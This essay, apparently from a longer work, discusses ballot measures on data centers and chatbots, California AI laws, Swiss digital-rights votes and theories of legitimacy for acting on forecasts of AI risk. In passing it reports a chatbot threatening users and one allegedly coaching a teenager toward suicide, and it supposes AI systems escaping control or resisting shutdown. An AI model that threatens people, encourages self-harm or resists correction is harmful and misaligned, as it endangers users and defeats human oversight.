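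Voters who rejected data centers also gave up possible benefits. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that data centers can bring jobs, investment and property tax revenue. The Wilmington project alone was worth $6 billion. But these benefits were a company's promises, so voters lost nothing they already had.

### Electricity, water, noise and land

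These votes appear to strongly support the view that publics will restrict a technology early, but they are much weaker evidence on whether voters would act against a speculative danger from AI. Most of the reasons people gave had nothing to do with such a danger. Trapnell lists demand for water and electricity, large sites, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on the local grid. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in Florida for Black Voters Matter, found that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, a campaigner who runs a farm ten miles from a proposed site worried about farmland.

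Most of the towns voted before anybody had built the data center, so the harm was still a forecast, but it was easy to check. Ohio already has more than 200 data centers, and *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, as saying that many Americans now judge the facilities by the experience of living near one. The financial costs are also concrete. In Joliet, Miller reports, developers are refusing to pay the electricity company ComEd $587 million in advance, which is meant to keep the project's costs off other customers' bills. In the earlier inequality, *p* was close to 1, and voters could see that without trusting an expert.

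The case for these bans also doesn't depend on AI being dangerous. A resident of Trenton would still have the noise and the electricity bill if AI were perfectly safe, or if the computers only streamed films. The bans are a poor way to prevent superintelligence, because they limit megawatts at one site, and a company that can't build in Trenton can train the same system in another state. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day could vote for a local ban and expect to keep using it, but might not expect that under a national limit.

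Some people were probably voting about AI as well. Parthasarathy mentions anger at the power of the technology companies, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists the economic impact of AI development among voters' concerns, along with energy bills and land use. Miller quotes a report of a national poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. This result and the September poll, in which AI came last of 13 issues, can both be right, because the national poll's wording put AI and data centers together and a voter can call several things a major factor. Nobody seems to have surveyed voters in these towns the way Swiss researchers do after a national ballot, so the reasons come from organizers, academics and reporters, and it is unknown how much each one mattered.

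The votes also took place where opponents had organized, since a town that wants a data center has little reason to vote on one. Citizens' petitions accounted for 31 of the 38 measures that Ballotpedia had counted by September, according to Montminy, and local governments referred the other seven. A petition in a small town needs few signatures. In Trenton, which has 8,197 registered voters, residents had 336 valid ones. The city council still refused to put their ban on the ballot, and the state's supreme court overruled it (Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*). Some opponents elsewhere failed to get a vote. In Joplin, Missouri, they collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, and in Independence, in the same state, a judge ruled that a tax break was not open to a referendum.

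This selection makes "40 of 41" look more impressive than it is, but it probably explains little of the margins. Mahoney reports that 77 percent of all voters on these measures rejected data centers. In a Gallup poll in May, about 70 percent of Americans opposed building one in their area, and 71 percent of Ohioans told Bowling Green State University in October that they favored a temporary ban. Hostility to data centers is widespread across the country, and the ballot results reflected it fairly well.

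Opponents of data centers have found statewide votes harder to get than local ones. Backers of a constitutional amendment to ban Ohio data centers above 25 megawatts did not collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July, though nine towns passed local versions. The backers now aim for November 2027, and a milder initiative in Massachusetts could reach voters in 2028. Politicians may act sooner, since Mansoor reports that the newly elected governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have all promised moratoriums. If large states stopped building data centers, AI development might slow down, but most people who voted for that would have been thinking about their water and electricity.

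### Rival measures on chatbots

Californians came closer to voting on what an AI product may do. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as they would to a friend. The law requires safeguards and lets families sue if a company's failure to provide them leads to a tragedy. CTV News' *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* links the law to the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots, and Newsom referred to "truly horrific and tragic examples" when he signed it.

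Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill, written by the children's nonprofit Common Sense Media. The group responded with a ballot initiative that would have kept minors away from chatbots capable of erotic conversation and taken smartphones out of schools. OpenAI then proposed its own initiative, which largely copied the law that Newsom had just signed. The initiative would have required chatbots to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide and to remind people every three hours that they were talking to a machine.

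Each text provided that whichever measure got more yes votes would win, according to CalMatters. That rule would probably have favored OpenAI's milder measure. A parent worried about chatbots could have voted yes on both, while somebody who thought the stricter measure's bans went too far could have voted yes only on the milder one. The milder measure would then have won even if a majority had approved the stricter one. Swiss counter-proposals often win in much the same way, but a parliament writes those, while a company facing lawsuits from families would have written this one.

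The two sides merged their proposals on January 9, 2026, and dropped both the ban on erotic chatbots for minors and the ban on phones in schools. The joint text, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, would have made companies estimate users' ages, submit to audits of risks to children and stop aiming advertisements at them. It would also have barred chatbots from simulating romance with a child or encouraging a child to withdraw from family and friends. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. Steve Padilla, the state senator behind the 2025 law, welcomed the compromise but thought lawmakers should handle the matter, partly because a text that voters approve is so hard to revise.

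OpenAI gave up the campaign in February. In March, a coalition of child safety and civil society groups wrote to the company to demand that it withdraw the initiative completely. EPIC, a coalition member, said the initiative would have limited families' ability to sue. The legislature then wrote its own law, which passed with overwhelming support from both parties, according to *A Victory for Children* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla). Newsom signed it on September 10, in a package that also keeps teenagers off "addictive" social media (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

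The new law has much in common with the joint measure, including age checks, parental controls and limits on advertising. It requires crisis support inside the app and a system for reporting incidents, and it makes companies liable if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conversations. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI helped negotiate the bill and supported the result. A year earlier, the company had backed efforts in Washington to stop states from regulating AI. Anthropic obtained an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18.

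### What a death changed

Legislators named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached him. According to LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026), the stories behind some of these bills would have sounded like fiction a decade ago.

After the death, opponents could no longer call the harm hypothetical, as they can with a forecast, and the argument moved on to who should write the rules and whether families could sue. The death did not settle how strict the rules should be. Newsom vetoed the tougher bill weeks after the Raine family sued, and the joint initiative dropped the outright ban. The case probably helped persuade OpenAI to negotiate, but so did the lawsuits and the threat of a stricter ballot measure, so it is hard to say how much of the law is due to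 the death alone.

California has also acted on a predicted harm before it caused any deaths. Since January 1, 2026, developers of the most capable models have had to report on their systems' risks and safety incidents, and the largest companies must publish a yearly plan for managing major risks. The law mostly requires disclosure. In September 2024, Newsom had vetoed the stricter SB 1047, which included legal liability for developers. California has so far responded to predicted catastrophe with reporting requirements and to the deaths of teenagers with liability. A handful of laws under one governor can't establish a rule, but this difference is roughly what one would expect from the research on disaster relief.

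### The commission that nobody voted on

On December 1, 2025, Alexander Oldham filed the initiative that came nearest to a vote on advanced AI. It would have set up a California AI Safety Commission of seven appointed experts. Companies above a certain size would have had to register, submit a plan to guard against specified harms and notify the commission before expanding what their systems could do. The commission could have limited the expansion if the plan was inadequate.

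The text on file with the California Attorney General would have required the commission to decide which systems were dangerous enough to regulate. The grounds for regulation were mass job losses, physical harm, loss of effective human control, threats to democracy through manipulation, and a dangerous concentration of power. Nearly every part of the policy addressed predicted harms. It was milder than the Sanders and Casar bill because it allowed delay only in limited circumstances and banned nothing permanently.

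The measure still carried serious penalties. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes fines of up to 20 percent of a company's Californian revenue, and prison terms of two to six years for some deliberate offenses. The office put the running cost at tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees on the companies would generally have covered. It was unsure whether companies would move work elsewhere, which would cost the state tax revenue. Households would have paid close to nothing directly, so the measure would have been a good test of whether voters accept a precaution against AI that looks free.

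Oldham's proposal never went to a vote. The state cleared it for signature gathering on February 5, and the effort ended three weeks later, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. Money may have been the reason. Ballotpedia (2025) puts the average cost of a Californian petition in 2024 at $15.08 per required signature. At that rate, the 546,651 signatures would have cost about $8.2 million, not including advertising. The campaign for another initiative filed that season, on the assets of charitable research organizations, published an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other very rich people to pay for it.

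The chatbot measures had the backing of a large nonprofit and one of the world's most valuable companies, and Oldham's commission had neither. The contrast between them therefore can't show that voters care about children but not about losing control of AI. It does show how a question about a predicted harm can fail to reach the ballot. The polls in which large majorities want strict rules can't measure that obstacle.

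### Digital rights and electronic identity in Switzerland

Swiss voters have decided several questions about digital technology, with very different results. Two of these votes passed with more than 90 percent in favor. They added a right to "digital integrity" to the cantonal constitutions of Geneva, in June 2023, and Neuchâtel, in November 2024, where 91.5 percent voted yes. Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right* traces the idea to Alexis Roussel, a former president of the Pirate Party, who wants people to be able to make claims for harm done to them as persons, not only as owners of data. The right protects people against misuse of their personal data. It also includes the right to be forgotten online and the right to an offline life, so public services can't become entirely digital.

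Almost no Swiss vote is that lopsided. The parties were nearly unanimous, the text banned nothing that people use, and no company stood to lose a product. It also left judges to decide later what the right requires. Critics think existing law already covers most of it, and one member of the federal parliament, which rejected a similar proposal in 2023, called it "more symbolic than useful". As with a distant climate target, but even more so, voters could approve the aim without being shown the cost. Zurich authorities were already warning that running every public service both online and offline would be expensive.

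In Zurich the Pirate Party easily collected more than the 6,000 signatures it needed for a vote on a stronger text, which adds the right "not to be judged by a machine" and the right not to be tracked, measured or analyzed. The first right would restrict how officials use AI, which neither Geneva nor Neuchâtel had stated so directly. But it concerns decisions about individuals and would apply to a crude scoring program as much as to an advanced model, so it would not limit what anybody may build.

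Support for electronic identity in the two national votes depended partly on who would run the system. It rose from about 36 percent for the privately run version in March 2021 to just over 50 percent for the state-run one in September 2025. The change of operator probably does not explain all of the rise, since people had also had four more years to get used to doing things online. Still, the rise is consistent with the American experiment in which support for the same gasoline tax depended on which institution managed the money. The cautious choice in these votes was no, because each law would introduce the new technology, and nearly half of voters still voted no when the state was in charge.

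Switzerland may also be the first country to vote nationally on duties for companies that provide generative AI. The Internet-Initiative's *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «Zum Schutz der Grundrechte und der Demokratie im digitalen Raum»* (2026), which appeared in the official gazette on March 3, would add an article to the federal constitution. It would cover communication platforms, search engines and providers whose automated or AI-based systems generate content. These companies would have to protect people from cybercrime and violations of their fundamental rights, prevent the spread of content that contains sexualized violence or incites violence, and limit systemic risks to democratic decisions, such as disinformation. Anybody could report a breach for free, and the companies would have to examine the report, act on it and publish what they did.

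Most of these harms are already happening, and the proposal regulates what AI produces and how people use it. A company could train a far more capable system without breaking any of the specific duties. The duty to protect fundamental rights is broader, and parliament could interpret it to include the right to life when it writes the law, but the text doesn't require that. The committee has until September 3, 2027, to collect its signatures, and a vote could come years after that. By then, Swiss voters may be thinking of AI that is very different from the AI of 2026.

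## When is it legitimate to act on a forecast?

A policy has support if people approve of it, and it is legitimate if the state may rightly enforce it even on people who disapprove. If a town voted by a wide margin to seize one family's house, the family would still have a good complaint. A parliament can raise a tax that most people dislike, and they still owe the money.

It is harder to show that a law is legitimate when the harm it addresses is only predicted. When a state bans something that is already injuring people, it can point to the injuries. A company barred from training a larger AI model may sincerely believe the danger is imaginary, and nobody can yet prove it wrong. Theorists disagree about what the government owes such a company. Some think a fair vote is enough, while others ask for evidence that the company could accept. Some people defend early action on behalf of those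 who are too young to vote or not yet born, and others argue that waiting would take the choice away.

### A fair vote

Hamburg's climate vote of October 2025 is a good test of the idea that a fair vote is enough to make acting on a forecast legitimate. The yes side won with the votes of 304,063 people, only 23 percent of the 1,312,260 entitled to vote, according to the Statistisches Amt für Hamburg und Schleswig-Holstein. About 20 percent voted no and 56 percent did not vote.

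Only 23 percent backed a target that binds the whole city, but everybody else had the chance to vote, and counting those who didn't as opponents would create the same problem as a turnout quorum. Low turnout is a problem only if those who stayed home wanted something else. Here, a small difference between them and those who voted could have changed the outcome. If everybody had taken part, the target would have failed unless at least 47.5 percent of the abstainers supported it, and we can't tell from the official result whether they did.

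A better defense of majority rule is that it treats people as equals and lets the losers try again. Hamburg's opposition leader already wants to move the deadline back if he wins in 2030. The target is easier to accept because it binds its opponents only until they persuade enough people.

The defense of majority rule is weaker when nobody can reverse the result. A parliament can lift a ban on an AI system, but it can't undo a catastrophe or recall a model whose files are freely available online. A majority vote to wait therefore has more authority than a majority vote for something irreversible, though waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a medicine.

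Majority rule also leaves out everyone without a vote. Hamburg's voting age is 16, so a child who was ten in 2025 had no say in a target that falls due when that child is 25. Majorities on a new subject may also be thin. In a summer 2025 poll of Californians by Klaus and colleagues, 46 percent were concerned about relatives using AI for companionship and 43 percent were not. Votes held a few months apart could easily have gone different ways, and it is hard to see why the earlier one should have more authority.

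### Evidence that opponents could accept

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that acting on a forecast requires more than majority support. They consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

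They argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are beliefs of this kind. Insurers can count past accidents, and astronomers can use physics and thousands of small asteroid strikes to estimate the chance of a huge one. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no similar past events and no tested theory to work from, so they have only their judgment. In a 2022 tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 percent. A costly limit on AI could be worth it at 3 percent but not at 0.38 percent, so the decision would depend on whose forecast the government used.

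Track records can't settle which forecaster is right about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

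Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the danger. A reader of their essay pointed out that if the risk is so uncertain, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that good policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

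Their principle may also rule out more than they intend. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects several of their premises, including the idea that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". A government that lets companies try to build superintelligence because the danger seems remote is also acting on a belief that many reasonable people dispute. Not every argument for caution needs a precise estimate. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* starts from the modest claim that there is at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within five years. That may justify caution, but it does not show that a ban is the right form of it.

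*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from appearing. AI companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem and never published a report on it. Lawyers commonly warn firms against putting dangers in writing, because the documents may end up in court. Demanding proof is also an old way to delay regulation. In 1965 a doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

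Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay rules on what companies may do with AI, such as a ban on certain models. But they think it is a reason to hurry with rules on how companies work, because those rules produce evidence. Such rules could require companies to register large models, report incidents and let outsiders assess the risks. The paper lists 15 such measures. By its count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one.

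This answer works well for reporting duties, because a company that has to file a report loses little even if the danger is imaginary, and so has little to complain about. It is a much weaker argument for a pause or a ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They were answering *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) by Derek Thompson, a journalist who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify restrictions on what companies release. They accept that precaution is sometimes right, but they want a stronger justification for measures that restrict people because of anticipated harm, burden people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. A president's emergency order could do all three, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would at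 least have to pass Congress.

The point about responsibility fits criminals who misuse a chatbot better than it fits an AI system that escapes control, since the company that built the escaped system is responsible. Their alternative is to make society more resilient by helping hospitals and power grids defend themselves and by screening orders for synthetic biological material. These measures restrict few people and should reduce misuse, but they would do less to stop a system that acts against its developers.

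### Acting for people who cannot vote

Today's laws will bind future citizens, who can neither vote nor judge the evidence. The political theorist Dennis Thompson says in *Representing future generations* (2010) that democracy suffers from "presentism", a bias in its laws toward people alive now. He blames voters' impatience, politicians' short time in office, and the fact that politicians answer only to existing citizens.

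Thompson wants governments to act as trustees of the democratic process and leave later citizens at least as much ability to govern themselves as people have today. He does not ask governments to look after future people's welfare in general, because nobody knows what people in 2150 will want. Today's laws also affect who will be born, so it is hard to say that a law harms any particular future person.

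He suggests giving this job to a commission or a citizens' assembly. That body could temporarily suspend a law or make a government justify the effects of its actions on future voters. It could not overrule the legislature by itself, and an independent court would review its objections. He rejects reserved seats in parliament for the future, partly because nobody could choose the members fairly. One proposal would give extra votes to members of environmental groups.

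Thompson's principle supports AI limits much more strongly against some dangers than against others. If humans lost control of superintelligence, or if one company or dictator controlled it, self-government could end permanently. Mass unemployment would also be a disaster, but a democracy could still decide how to respond.

The principle also counts against a ban that later voters can't lift. Thompson warns that constitutional prohibitions can make it hard to respond to technological change. A permanent constitutional ban on superintelligence would protect future citizens' power to govern themselves but also take away part of it. An ordinary law avoids most of this problem because future citizens could repeal it.

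Emmelhainz argues in *Intergenerational Legitimacy* that a decision is partly illegitimate if the people making it ignore its effects on future generations. On that view, a government must justify dismissing a serious forecast as much as acting on one.

Anyone can claim to speak for the unborn, and that is dangerous. A campaigner can claim that future people want safety, and a drug company that they want cures, and neither has to answer to them in an election. Thompson expects trustees to have too little power rather than too much. That is plausible for a body that can only cause delay, but it would not be reassuring if a president banned a technology by decree in the name of future generations.

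### Acting while the choice is still open

In *The social control of technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Once people know the consequences, control is "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a new technology keeps changing and that its effects appear only when companies sell it widely and people come to depend on it.

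Collingridge thought the dilemma called for decisions that people could correct cheaply, rather than for early bans or better prediction. According to Genus and Stirling, he favored keeping several technical options available, choosing projects with low fixed costs, and avoiding decisions that societies can't take in small steps.

An AI system that could resist being switched off would be about as hard to correct as a technology can be, so Collingridge's approach gives a strong reason not to build one. A temporary pause is much easier to correct. But a pause can delay the experience that would show whether the fear was justified, so its value depends on what people learn in the meantime.

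Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 700 and has a 5 percent chance of causing harm of 10,000. Going ahead now has an expected value of 700 − 500 = 200. Waiting five years would reduce the benefits by 100. If research in those years shows for certain whether the technology is dangerous, the country will go ahead only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 600 = 570. If the research is inconclusive and the country goes ahead anyway, waiting is worth 600 − 500 = 100. With these figures, waiting is better than going ahead now if the research has more than about a 21 percent chance of settling the question. That condition may be hard to meet for superintelligence, since studies of weaker systems might not show whether it is dangerous.

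Delay also makes a technology harder to limit, because it gains users and investors who will resist. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and he thought competition made it worse because rivals concentrate on improving the technology they have and stop considering others. Forecasts can also entrench a technology. Energy planners who expected demand to grow built more supply, and consumers then used more energy. AI companies that build data centers for the demand they predict may be increasing demand in a similar way.

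Collingridge's approach offers less help on who should make these decisions. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to determine who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over more powerful firms and experts.

### A risk that nobody agreed to

Supporters of early limits sometimes use the argument about consent too. Nobody voted to let companies build systems that might escape human control, they say, so doing nothing also exposes people to a danger they haven't agreed to.

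One objection is that it is wrong to put people at risk without their consent. The usual reply is that nearly everything people do puts others at some risk. A rule that required everybody's consent would forbid cars. Like the strong precautionary principle, it would also forbid banning them, because a ban puts some people at risk too. Someone who is afraid of flying can take the train, but the objection still has force when the possible harm is enormous and people can't opt out, as with an AI catastrophe.

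Inaction can also leave nobody accountable. Voters know whom to blame if a parliament votes down a limit on AI, but if it never holds a vote, the companies decide by default. The charge of unaccountability is therefore a better argument for making parliaments decide openly than for any particular decision.

Consent is even harder to get across borders. If a laboratory in California lost control of an AI system, it could endanger people in Kenya, and an American ban could delay a malaria drug they need, but they have no vote on the laboratory's work or the ban. Fritsch (2023), in *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations*, argues that democratic governments owe consideration to the global poor as well as to future people. Dennis Thompson adds that national borders matter less the further ahead one looks, because nobody knows which countries our descendants will live in.

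A country can probably restrain its own companies without asking foreigners. The Kenyans would lose early use of a product that nobody had promised them, but an escaped system could injure them. People generally have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be helped. This argument would fail if a ban in one country let a more reckless country build the system first.

A treaty would give foreigners some say through their governments, though many of these are not elected. It would also need enforcement. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of inspections and diplomacy, and sometimes military force. That effort could at least focus on enriched uranium, and they think AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. Proposals for a United Nations guardian for future generations are milder, but according to Thompson, member states have always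 blocked them.

### What citizens recommend after hearing the evidence

Majority decisions are easier to defend when the people making them know the subject. A citizens' assembly tries to inform a small group of ordinary people, chosen more or less at random, by having them question experts for days or months before making recommendations.

Denmark pioneered a small version, the consensus conference, in which a panel of usually ten to sixteen lay people questions experts in public and writes a joint report. The first, in 1987, covered gene technology in industry and farming. Parliament then kept genetic engineering of animals out of the country's first biotechnology research program. This decision applied only to public research money, so it was much milder than the ban that Swiss voters rejected in 1998.

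France's Citizens' Convention for Climate was far more ambitious. After the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax, 150 citizens met between October 2019 and June 2020 and agreed on 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends. Parliament weakened others. The convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two chambers could not agree on the wording. The members gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had followed their proposals.

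In Ireland, 99 citizens considered climate policy in 2017, and 80 percent said they would pay higher taxes on activities that produce a lot of carbon. Parliament later wrote yearly increases in the carbon tax into law. Voters in Washington State and Switzerland, by contrast, rejected carbon taxes. But the Irish citizens faced no advertising campaign, and their recommendation did not commit anyone to paying the tax.

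The wider public does not always accept what a citizens' assembly proposes. Thompson's main example of ordinary citizens mastering a technical subject is British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform. Its proposal won 58 percent in a 2005 referendum, just short of the 60 percent the province required. In a second referendum four years later, only 39 percent voted yes.

Panels on AI have had narrower tasks. In 2019, two 18-person juries in England considered whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, most jurors preferred accuracy. Jurors cared more about explanations when a system screened job applicants or offenders. In 2023, an 11-member People's Panel on AI, held around the British government's AI Safety Summit, called for a global body to govern the technology. In early 2024, 60 randomly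 chosen Belgians drew up advice on AI for their country's presidency of the EU Council, after negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act.

These three panels had little visible effect on law, and none of them had to decide whether companies should stop building more powerful systems. But the English juries suggest that informed people weigh a new technology's benefits case by case, as Swiss voters did when they protected medical research.

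Members of an assembly on superintelligence would depend on experts to tell them how large the danger is. Because the experts disagree, whoever chose the speakers could influence the result. Eleven or even 150 people also can't consent on behalf of a country. An assembly is more useful for testing whether a proposal holds up under careful argument before a parliament or the voters decide. The French case suggests that the government should also have to answer each recommendation by a fixed date.

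### Rules that later voters can change

People who reject a forecast have less reason to object to a rule based on it if the rule can end when the forecast proves wrong. Legislators usually provide for this by setting an end date, but that does little if they keep renewing the rule, as they have with the Swiss moratorium on GM crops.

A stronger review clause would state what evidence would end the ban and require an independent body to report on that evidence. It could also require a larger majority for each renewal. Requiring a larger majority would make a mistaken ban easier to end, but it would also let a minority of legislators end a necessary one. That risk may be acceptable for a GM crop, but if a ban on superintelligence lapsed because the legislature was deadlocked, that could be the worst outcome. The safer default for superintelligence is for the ban to continue until parliament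 votes to lift it.

Compensation can answer the complaint that a few people pay for everybody's safety. Switzerland compensated the builders of the abandoned Kaiseraugst nuclear plant. Compensating companies early is cheaper because they have spent less. But a promise to compensate AI companies could encourage them to start dangerous projects to be paid for stopping. The case is stronger for helping workers and patients who depend on a product that a new rule takes away, since they did nothing to create the danger.

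The chatbot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed in California had the opposite fault from the Swiss moratorium, because it would have been too hard for lawmakers to change. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, critics said that its child protections covered only "severe harms" and left out emotional distress. The two-thirds requirement would have made it hard for lawmakers to add the missing protections. EPIC also objected that the measure would lock in protections that were too narrow.

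California's general rule is stricter. The legislature can't amend a law that voters passed by initiative without asking them again, unless the initiative allows it, so a two-thirds clause gives the legislature a power it would otherwise lack. CalMatters (2026) reported that the merged measure would amend the state constitution, but LAist gave the signature target for an ordinary law. If it had been a constitutional amendment, the legislature could only have proposed a change by a two-thirds vote and sent it back to voters.

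Such locks stop a legislature from quietly undoing what voters have just approved. But a lock also protects whatever the sponsor wrote, and Klaus and colleagues report that Californians already think special interests have too much influence over initiatives. Washington State has a sensible compromise. Its legislature needs a two-thirds majority to amend an initiative in the first two years, and an ordinary majority after that.

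Two years is a long time for a rule about AI. A measure could let lawmakers strengthen the rule immediately by a simple majority but make them wait before weakening it. That would suit voters who mainly fear doing too little, but not those who think the forecast is wrong. It would be simpler to leave the details to an ordinary law, such as the chatbot law that California's legislature passed in 2026 after OpenAI dropped its campaign. A later legislature can amend that law without a popular vote.
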